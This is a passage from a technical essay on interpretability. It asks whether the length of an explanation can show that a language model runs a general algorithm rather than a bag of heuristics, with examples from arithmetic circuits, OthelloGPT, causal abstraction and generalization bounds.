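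The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations. This figure is based on the correct answer's score as a fraction of the highest score, not on the share of problems the circuit gets right. It was measured on a circuit that keeps every MLP neuron. In a further test, keeping 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 per operation, was enough to keep faithfulness high.

The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity for operands from 0 to 300. One neuron raises the scores of the answers 250 through 259 when the sum is in roughly that range. Another responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The researchers compared the plots with a list of rule types compiled by eye, and matched 91% of the neurons to at least one type. A match required an overlap of only 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts that fitted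 the rule.

Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fitted that type's rule. Accuracy generally fell less on prompts that didn't fit it. It didn't fall to zero, partly because each prompt fits several rules and the others still favour the right answer.

In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the prompts with incorrect answers had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less in total. A shortage of rules therefore doesn't explain the model's mistakes. An explanation also has to state how strongly each neuron acts, because a list of which rules apply would miss many of the errors.

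### An illustrative estimate in bits

The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* argues that heuristics are a good way to understand neural networks in general, but concedes that a bag of unlimited size could describe almost anything. The size of the bag therefore matters. Nikankin and colleagues didn't measure theirs in bits, so the estimate below is only an illustration, and it depends on these assumptions:

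- Naming a neuron among the 14,336 in its layer takes 14 bits.
- Choosing its rule takes 12 bits. The researchers' definitions allow about 4,600 rules for addition: some 355 ranges, 249 remainders, 3,990 digit patterns (such as "1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place") and one rule for equal operands.
- Describing its output takes 8 bits, for a single strength that applies to every answer the rule favours.
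- The 9% of neurons without a match also follow rules of this length.
- The attention heads, the earlier layers and the network's standard operations add nothing.

This gives 34 bits per neuron, or about 109,000 bits for all 3,200.

The researchers mapped the heuristics only for operands up to 300, so the matching lookup table is smaller than the 5-million-bit table that covers every sum up to 1,000. That range has 90,601 operand pairs and 601 possible sums, so its plain table takes about 836,000 bits. Entropy coding and ignoring operand order reduce it to about 407,000 bits. The heuristics are 13% as long as the plain table and 27% as long as the compressed one. If the same rules also worked for every sum up to 1,000, they would be 2% as long as the 5-million-bit table, but nobody has shown that they do.

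The assumption about outputs matters most. Many neurons that respond to a single operand send signals to later neurons instead of favouring particular answers, and a single strength can't describe such a signal. The table below shows the effect of recording more about each neuron in the explanation. Every row includes the 14 bits needed to name the neuron.

| Recorded for each neuron | Bits per neuron | All 3,200 neurons | Compared with the 836,000-bit table |
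|---|---|---|---|
| One rule and one strength | 34 | 109,000 | 13% |
| Two rules and two strengths | 54 | 173,000 | 21% |
| One rule and ten answers, each with a strength | 206 | 659,000 | 79% |
| One rule and a strength for every possible sum | 4,834 | 15 million | 18 times as long |
| All the neuron's weights, at 8 bits each | 98,318 | 315 million | 376 times as long |

The explanation is shorter than the plain table only if it uses fewer than about 261 bits per neuron. Writing out the weights of the roughly 288 unmatched neurons would take 28 million bits, which could put the explanation over that limit by itself. Leaving these neurons out is reasonable only if the other neurons' rules predict the model's answers well without them.

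The 60% threshold raises a similar problem. A rule about the last digit of one operand covers about 9,000 of the 90,601 prompts. If a neuron only just meets the threshold, correcting the list of prompts that activate it takes about 30,000 bits, far more than stating the rule takes. An explanation of the model's answers needs to correct only the errors that affect the final answer, because errors in different rules may cancel out.

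### Charging for the errors

Nikankin and colleagues disabled some neurons and kept others, but they did not replace the neurons with their rules and count how many answers stayed the same, so the size of the residual is unknown. The next table covers several assumed success rates. It is based on the shortest version of the rules and the assumption that the errors have no pattern.

| Model's answers that the rules predict | Corrections (bits) | Rules and corrections (bits) |
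|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16,000 | 125,000 |
| 95% | 68,000 | 177,000 |
| 80% | 233,000 | 341,000 |
| 50% | 509,000 | 617,000 |

The explanation is still shorter than both versions of the lookup table at 80%, but at 50% it is longer than the version that ignores operand order.

A short addition program describes the model's answers in far fewer bits. The carrying procedure takes about 2,450 bits under the assumptions used earlier. Llama3-8B gets 97% of these sums right, so correcting the program's predictions to match the model's mistakes takes another 43,000 bits, for a total of about 45,000. The heuristics would take 109,000 bits, more than twice as many, even if they predicted every mistake.

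The comparison shows that the answers have a regularity that a list of 3,200 separate rules doesn't reflect. It doesn't show that Llama3-8B carries digits, and the experiments with disabled neurons suggest that the model uses heuristics instead. But if the rules themselves follow a pattern, a shorter description of the same neurons may exist.

### Waves instead of separate rules

One possible pattern is a set of waves. A neuron that responds to operands ending in 2 is active once every ten numbers, like a wave with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to a range of numbers resembles part of a much longer wave.

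In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and the model got 99.74% of new sums right. They decomposed its scores for possible answers into waves, and found that long waves indicate the answer's approximate size, while waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 help determine its last digit. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five strongest waves is highest at 108.

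Removing the long waves from the MLP layers' outputs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, with typical errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers' outputs reduced it to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. This is good evidence that the model uses both kinds of wave. If five waves were enough for every sum, listing their periods and strengths would take about 80 bits, but a complete explanation would also have to include how the layers line up the waves with the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only part of the mechanism, and note that this model had received special training on addition.

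*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a fuller procedure for three models without such training. Each model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Attention heads copy the helices for the two operands to the last position. In GPT-J, one of the three models, MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. This description is as short as that of the rotation method for modular addition.

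The description is much longer at the level of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1%, and the model still answered 80% of prompts correctly. When they replaced each neuron's input with a formula containing 27 fitted numbers, the model kept roughly 75% of the accuracy it had with the same neurons' real inputs. At 8 bits per number and 19 bits to identify each neuron, the formulas take about 1.1 million bits, compared with 76,000 for a lookup table covering the same operands, 0 to 99.

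A simpler formula might use just the strongest wave for each neuron. Specifying the wave's period (one of four), the quantity it tracks (either operand or their sum), its strength and its phase would take about 20 bits. A heuristic rule and its strength also take 20 bits in the estimate above, so waves don't shorten the description of individual neurons by much. They would shorten the whole description if one formula could generate the settings of thousands of neurons, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons turn the operands' helices into the helix for the sum.

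The explanation accounts for some of GPT-J's mistakes. Of the model's wrong numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Because the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. Using this pattern reduces the average correction for a wrong number from 7.6 bits to about 3.5.

Two findings suggest that the explanation might not extend far. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, and the helix for the sum fits Llama3.1-8B's internal signals less well than those of the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

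Later work on the same Llama model provides the strongest evidence for a shorter description. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in ordinary addition and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for a wave with a particular period. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

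To test this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. The copied state still produced the right sum 63% of the time when the model had answered the month question incorrectly.

If each of the 28 neurons needed a formula with 27 numbers, all the formulas would take about 6,400 bits, or 8% of the length of the lookup table for operands from 1 to 100. The same formulas would help to explain the three calendar and clock tasks, so their length per input would be even lower. But they describe only the step that combines the operands. A complete explanation must also cover how earlier layers supply the operands and how later layers turn the sum into a number, a month or a day. Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their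 normal strength to change the model's answers by adjusting them directly, which suggests that the waves alone may not fully control those later layers.

### Approximate size and last digit

In a 2025 study on the interpretability research website Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two pathways that work in parallel. One combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a last digit of 5, and the two results together give 95.

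The researchers use the term "lookup-table features" for the features that combine the operands. The one for final digits 6 and 9 is active in many other contexts. For example, it helps predict the year of a journal's 36th volume when the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for final digits 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses one small table of final digits for many tasks, much as Llama reuses its shared neurons.

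How fast the description grows depends on how the other pathway computes the approximate sum. Suppose it uses a table of operand bands. Each band can be at most five numbers wide, because with wider bands more than one possible sum could have the right last digit. For operands below 100, there are 20 bands and 400 pairs of bands, so that table takes about 2,100 bits. The table of last digits takes another 330, for a total about 31 times shorter than the full lookup table. For operands below 1,000, there are 40,000 pairs of bands and the total is about 346,000 bits, which is 32 times shorter than the full table. This description and the full table therefore grow at almost the same rate. If the model instead added approximate sizes with one rule for all numbers, the description would hardly grow at all. A trace of 36 + 59 isn't enough to tell which method the model uses.

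When asked how it got 95, the model generated the explanation that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation is short and predicts the answer, but it doesn't match the pathways the researchers found.

### Wider ranges and newer models

Studies from 2026 test larger numbers, but mostly measure accuracy. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested added poorly as the numbers got longer. In the three models below, most mistakes came from misaligning the operands or from carrying wrongly in a borderline column, for instance carrying a 1 when the digits add up to 9. Together, these two errors accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

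The borderline mistakes largely fit a simple formula. If the model has a probability p of making a mistake in each borderline column, its probability of getting a sum with n such columns right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A short explanation could therefore consist of the carrying procedure and a value for p. With p at 1%, recording where the mistakes occur would add about 0.08 bits per borderline column. This explanation would describe the model's answers but not necessarily the mechanism that produces them.

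*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also finds that when models write out the steps of an addition, their accuracy generally falls as the operands get longer. Among sums with operands of the same length, however, longer chains of carries don't consistently lower accuracy. The explanation of a written calculation could differ greatly from that of an answer produced in a single pass, so the two should have separate growth curves.

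The mechanism may also change when an answer no longer fits in one token. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When sums took several tokens, the models had to calculate each token modulo 1,000 and developed circular representations of numbers. When sums took one token, several strategies worked, and the representations varied with the training algorithm. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) covers sums of several numbers and reports that a model's internal states cluster by the answer digit and, within each cluster, by the carry from the previous column. An explanation based on single-token sums might therefore need a new part for longer numbers.

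By late 2026, no one appears to have published a growth curve for an explanation of how a language model does arithmetic. Repeating Nikankin and colleagues' analysis on the same model with operands up to 100, 200 and 400 could provide one. It would also help to control for the layout of the problems. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) takes small models trained on two-digit sums and tests them on problems such as 049 + 007, which have a three-digit layout but numbers no larger than those in training. If a model fails on these, its errors on real three-digit sums may come partly from the layout.

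### Legal moves in Othello

OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained it on random sequences of legal moves without giving it the rules. A move is legal if it places a piece on an empty square next to a straight line of the opponent's pieces that ends with one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board.

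*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 (F1 penalises both missed patterns and false alarms). In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each favour a single move detect 75.2% of the patterns at that standard. Counting all neurons with a score above 0.9 raises the figure to 90.6%. The researchers' best guess is that the model uses only a bag of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it has also learned a single succinct algorithm.

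A lookup table is of little use as a baseline here, because any plausible set of rules is far shorter. There are up to 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, ways to fill the board, though many can't occur in a game. The network's own weights are a more demanding baseline.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes each neuron with a decision tree with at most four questions in a row about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A full tree takes about 250 bits, while a neuron's weights take about 8,200 at 8 bits per weight. Replacing the weights of those 913 neurons with trees would shorten the layer's description by only 43%, because the other 1,135 neurons would still need their weights. When Singh and colleagues made such replacements in whole groups of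 layers, the model's accuracy remained high, so the trees capture most of what those neurons contribute.

Writing out all 1,036 patterns at 12 bits each takes about 12,000 bits, but a short program could generate them by looping over squares, directions and line lengths. A reader of the 2024 report similarly argued that a transformer has to check many squares at once, so an ordinary algorithm rewritten to run in parallel could look like a mass of unrelated local rules. The reader suggested that the rules may count as an algorithm if a short program can generate them all. For OthelloGPT, that program would have to generate the rules the neurons actually follow, including their mistakes and the patterns they miss, not just the rules of Othello.

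## Why a short explanation can still fall short of a general algorithm

A short program that generated all of OthelloGPT's rules would shorten the explanation, but the network would still apply the rules separately. Similarly, suppose a network that adds numbers below 100 has one component for each pair of ten-wide bands, so the component for the 30s and the 50s favours answers from 80 to 98. Listing the components one by one takes 100 rules, but a loop can generate them all from one instruction: for tens digits i and j, favour answers from 10(i + j) to 10(i + j) + 18. The loop describes the components accurately and looks like a single procedure, but the network still has no component for numbers in the 130s.

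An investigator can shorten the description of a stored table in the same way. Describing the table of sums below 100 takes 76,000 bits only if the investigator writes out every entry. "One entry for each pair of numbers, giving their sum" is an equally true description of the mechanism and takes perhaps a few hundred bits.

An investigator can detect both cases by disabling components. Disabling one band component makes the answers to 1% of the pairs wrong, and disabling one stored entry makes a single answer wrong. In a network that carries digits, disabling the part that computes the carry from the units column makes 45% of the sums wrong. The investigator should therefore report how many inputs depend on each component as well as the explanation's length.

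### Short programs that the network doesn't run

A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random. Suppose someone uses one to label 10,000 pictures "yes" or "no", then trains a network until it has memorised the labels. A program of perhaps 500 bits, including the generator's starting number, can predict all 10,000 of the network's outputs, but the network stores the labels and doesn't run the generator. Testing the network on a 10,001st picture would probably reveal this, because the network can't compute the generator's next label.

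Some short programs are general but too slow to be what a network is doing. "Try every possible divisor until one fits" finds a factor of any composite number, however large, but for a number near a trillion it can need up to a million divisions. If a network performs only 100,000 multiplications per input and still answers correctly, it must be using a different method. Comparing the explanation's operation count with the network's rules out this kind of explanation, which would score well on description length alone.

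### Shortcuts and easy targets

The rule "a number is prime unless 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it" is right for every whole number from 11 to 120, because every composite number in that range has a prime factor below 11. The rule first fails at 121, which is 11 × 11, and between 121 and 1,000 it wrongly classifies 63 composite numbers as prime. If a network really uses this rule, a short explanation of its answers up to 120 can be correct about both the outputs and the mechanism, but it would be wrong to call the rule a general test for primes.

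Widening the range exposes the shortcut, but a small extension may not be enough. A network that checks all the primes up to 31 makes no mistakes until 1,369 (37 × 37). Random tests can also miss rare failures. The explanation helps because its list of divisors shows which number to try first. Gao and colleagues similarly used their explanation of a bracket-counting circuit to predict that the circuit would fail on long lists.

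Other explanations look impressive because the network's outputs are easy to predict. If a network reports whether a number below one million is a perfect square, a 5,000-bit explanation is 200 times shorter than the plain lookup table, but an entropy-coded table takes only about 11,400 bits. The investigator should also test the explanation separately on squares, since an explanation that fails on all 1,000 of them still has an overall error rate of only 0.1%.

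### Information hidden in weights and maps

Abudy and colleagues warn that even a weight with a small value can hide information in its digits. For example, someone could write 1,000 yes-or-no answers as the binary digits of a single number between 0 and 1. To look up answer n, a network multiplies this number by 2ⁿ, drops the fractional part and checks whether the result is odd. Judged by its number of components, this network would look like a tiny program, even though it is a table of 1,000 stored answers.

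Counting the weight's full precision removes the advantage. If the answers follow no pattern, the weight needs about 1,000 bits, or about 4,000 in Abudy and colleagues' fraction code, because the numerator and denominator can each have about 1,000 binary digits. Rounding the weight also shows that its digits store the answers, since a 16-bit version keeps only about the first 16 answers.

An investigator can also unintentionally hide information in the map between the network and the explanation. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. An alignment map specifies which part of the network's internal state supposedly holds some intermediate value of the algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy that part from one run to the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

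Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network and an algorithm can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself and return an internal state that produces the required answer.

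They also trained such maps on the Pythia family of language models. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, and the algorithm first worked out the order in which the names appeared. With a complicated map, even networks with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. For the model with 410 million parameters, simpler maps reached a perfect match only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only at the end. The complexity of the map therefore helps distinguish trained networks from random ones, which a perfect match alone can't do.

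This is a good reason to count the map as part of the explanation. For an internal state of 512 numbers, specifying one direction takes about 4,100 bits at 8 bits per number, while a full 512 × 512 matrix takes about 2.1 million. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and note that researchers never settled the same question for probes. Adding the map's bits to the total at least makes the tradeoff explicit, although the result depends on how the map is encoded.

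Short maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The model also has a neuron that is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. But a map can use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the state along that halfway direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man raises both the gender neuron and the verb signal by 1. If the verb signal is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, the model switches from "is" to "are", as if gender determined the verb.

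The researchers found such "parasite features" with linear maps in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Counting bits doesn't rule them out, because the map may need only one direction. In the imagined model, changing the gender neuron by itself would show that it has no effect. Separating the two directions is harder in real networks, where neither is likely to be completely inactive. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) identifies a similar limit in information-theoretic criteria generally, which measure what information is present but not how the system transforms it.

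### What compression bounds prove

The error bound from Yang, Li and colleagues covered only rules that fit every example. A looser version, known as an Occam bound, also covers rules that make some mistakes. Suppose someone fixes a code for all possible rules before seeing the data, then measures how often the rules are wrong on n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with a codeword of L bits satisfies

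true error rate ≤ error rate on the examples + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance. The probability that its error rate on the examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). To cover all the rules at once, the proof assigns each one a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L). The constraint on codewords from the first section ensures that these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

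The table below shows how far the true error rate could exceed the error rate on the examples, with 95% confidence.

| Length of the rule | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 6.0 percentage points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 bits | 18.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 bits | 58.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 100,000 bits | no guarantee | 18.6 points |

The bound also applies to an explanation of a network if we treat the explanation as the rule and the network's outputs as the right answers. Length matters because the investigator may have found and tested the explanation on the same inputs. If a single finished explanation were tested on 10,000 fresh inputs, the margin would be only 1.2 percentage points, whatever the explanation's length.

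PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single rules to probability distributions over rules. They replace the length of the codeword with the KL divergence between the distribution after training and one fixed beforehand. Applying either kind of bound to a large network requires a very compact code. For a network with a million weights at 16 bits each, the Occam bound would guarantee nothing without more than 5.5 million examples.

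*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces how researchers obtained useful generalization guarantees. Dziugaite and Roy obtained them in 2017 for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and others later did so by compressing networks trained on more than 1.2 million images. But a guarantee obtained through compression applies to the compressed network and may not hold for the original.

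Generalization bounds now cover large language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight. The average loss on the training text is about 2.9 bits per token, and the bound adds 2.6 bits for a rounded and slightly smoothed version of the model. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so the guarantee is meaningful but loose.

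*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more compact code. A student network generates candidate training texts, and a teacher network that learns from real data selects one for the student to train on. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the random seed and the list of selections can repeat the training and recover the student exactly. Each selection takes few bits to record if the student and teacher nearly agree.

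For language models with about 20 training tokens per weight, this code takes around one bit per weight. For billion-parameter models, it gives better guarantees than 4-bit rounding would, even if rounding did not make the models worse. Larger models also need fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which is strong evidence that the number of weights overstates how much a network has learned. But the code describes only the student, and measuring its length requires running the training.

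None of these results shows that a network has a general algorithm. Like the theorem on short programs, they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, so a guarantee for numbers below 1,000 doesn't cover 4,711 + 2,908. They also bound only the average error. Pairs of one-digit numbers make up 0.01% of all pairs below 1,000, so a network could get them all wrong with little effect on the guarantee. The bound depends only on length and error, so a bag of heuristics gets the same guarantee as a carrying procedure that matches it on both.

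### General algorithms with long descriptions

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a general algorithm can have a long explanation when its task has many necessary cases. Writing the numbers from 1 to 19 in English takes 19 different words, so the shortest explanation is essentially a lookup table. Eight more words, from "twenty" to "ninety", extend the range to 99. Adding "hundred" and "thousand" covers everything up to 999,999, with 29 words in all. An investigator who tested only the numbers up to 19 would miss the rule, because only wider ranges show that the explanation hardly grows as it covers more numbers.

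An algorithm may also be long because it repeats a computation to reduce errors. If three copies of an adding procedure each err independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If the copies have different weights, the explanation may have to describe each separately, making it roughly three times as long. Disabling one copy might have almost no effect, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Disabling two or three copies together would reveal their role.

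Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models such as neural networks, suggests that learning might favour some kinds of error correction. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, λ. As the allowed excess loss ε gets smaller, the volume of weight settings that stay within it shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Specifying a good enough setting therefore takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

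Suppose a network has one weight w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², keeping it below 1/10,000 requires w to be within 0.01 of zero, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, and λ is 1/4. Specifying w takes half as many bits in the second case, about 3.3 instead of 6.6, because w can be less precise. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning with enough data favors those with a lower λ.

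Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply this to programs that a machine may misread. Suppose the machine misreads a symbol with a small probability w. If one misreading spoils the output, the output's error rate grows in proportion to w and the loss in proportion to w², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can correct any single misreading, only two or more can spoil the output, so the loss grows in proportion to w⁴ and the symbol adds at most 1/4. In general, if there are d possible errors and the program can correct any C of them at once, λ is at most d / [2(C + 1)].

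Their example is a small program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. They consider 30 possible errors in its code and run it for two steps on six inputs of one or two letters. Twenty-four of the errors never change the answer when they occur only once. If only those 24 can occur, λ is at most 6, compared with a limit of 12 without error correction.

The essay *Simple versus Short* made an earlier version of this argument and concluded that simplicity in Bayesian statistics isn't just short description length. It notes that a program can correct errors by running several times and taking a majority vote. Suppose a 100-symbol program has no error correction and every symbol matters, so λ is 50. Running it three times, rereading the same symbols each time, lowers their contribution to λ to 25. If the loop and the vote need 30 more unprotected symbols, they add 15. The new program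 is 30% longer, but its λ falls from 50 to 40.

Redundancy doesn't always lower λ. Writing out three separate copies of the program would take 300 symbols and raise λ to 75, even if the vote between them never failed. Murfet and Troiani also restrict their result to a stated set of errors, because a mistake in the final step can't be corrected afterward. Whether added error correction lowers λ therefore depends on which errors can occur.

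The conflict with MDL is smaller than it first appears, because the learning coefficient λ is itself related to a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that, for n examples, there is a two-part code whose excess length grows mainly as λ log n. This code uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The paper also tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding their weights until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Over much of training, models with a higher estimated λ needed proportionally finer rounding. However, the true values of λ for these models are unknown, and the estimates depend on the settings used to make them.

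This applies most directly to Bayesian learning. *Simple versus Short* says it is unknown whether ordinary network training prefers error correction. It suggests "backup heads", attention heads that can take over when others fail, as a possible example. If training does have this preference, the network's algorithm might be longer than the shortest one that fits the data.

### Counting every bit and widening the range

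A defender of description length can reply that most of these failures come from incomplete measurements. Abudy and colleagues make part of this argument when they say that MDL penalises hidden information wherever it is in the network. The defender can add that a rule which isn't general should fail, or need a longer explanation, on a wider range of inputs.

| Problem | Does counting every bit help? | Does widening the range help? | Additional check |
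|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that works only on the tested range | No | Yes, if the range is wide enough | Test where the explanation predicts failure |
| Nearly constant output | Yes, with an entropy-coded table | Not necessarily | Test rare outputs separately |
| Separate rules or entries that a loop can generate | No | Yes, for a fixed network | Disable one component at a time |
| Short program that the network doesn't run | No | Sometimes | Compare operations and internal states |
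| Answers hidden in a precise weight | Yes | Yes | Round the weight |
| Complicated alignment map | Usually | Sometimes | Try the same type of map on an untrained network |
| Short map that joins unrelated directions | No | Not necessarily | Change each direction separately |
| General algorithm that is redundant or has many cases | No, it makes the explanation longer | Yes, the length levels off | Disable redundant parts together |

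The reply works best for hidden weights and easy targets. It is weaker for shortcuts, because no finite set of tests rules out a failure just beyond the tested inputs. The undecidability result for C-RASP shows that an investigator with complete descriptions of two programs may still not know how far to test to find a difference between them. A proof can settle the question for a simple network, as it did for the one that counts a's and b's, but such proofs are rare.

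Some networks can't receive inputs from a wider range, such as one with symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112. An investigator can check every possible input to such a network, but this shows only that the procedure works for modulus 113. A network that can receive wider inputs might fail on them for reasons unrelated to the procedure being studied. For example, it might carry digits correctly but lose track of their positions after the twentieth digit. Its carrying procedure would still be general, even though the network as a whole couldn't add longer numbers. To test for this, an investigator could supply the correct position signals for longer numbers and see whether the carrying then works.

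The hardest problem to fix is a short explanation that also predicts the results of interventions but misidentifies the cause. In the gender example, testing a wider range of sentences wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the gender neuron and the verb signal would still be there. Adding more bits to the lookup table wouldn't reveal it either. An investigator has to separate the two signals and test whether the network itself connects them.
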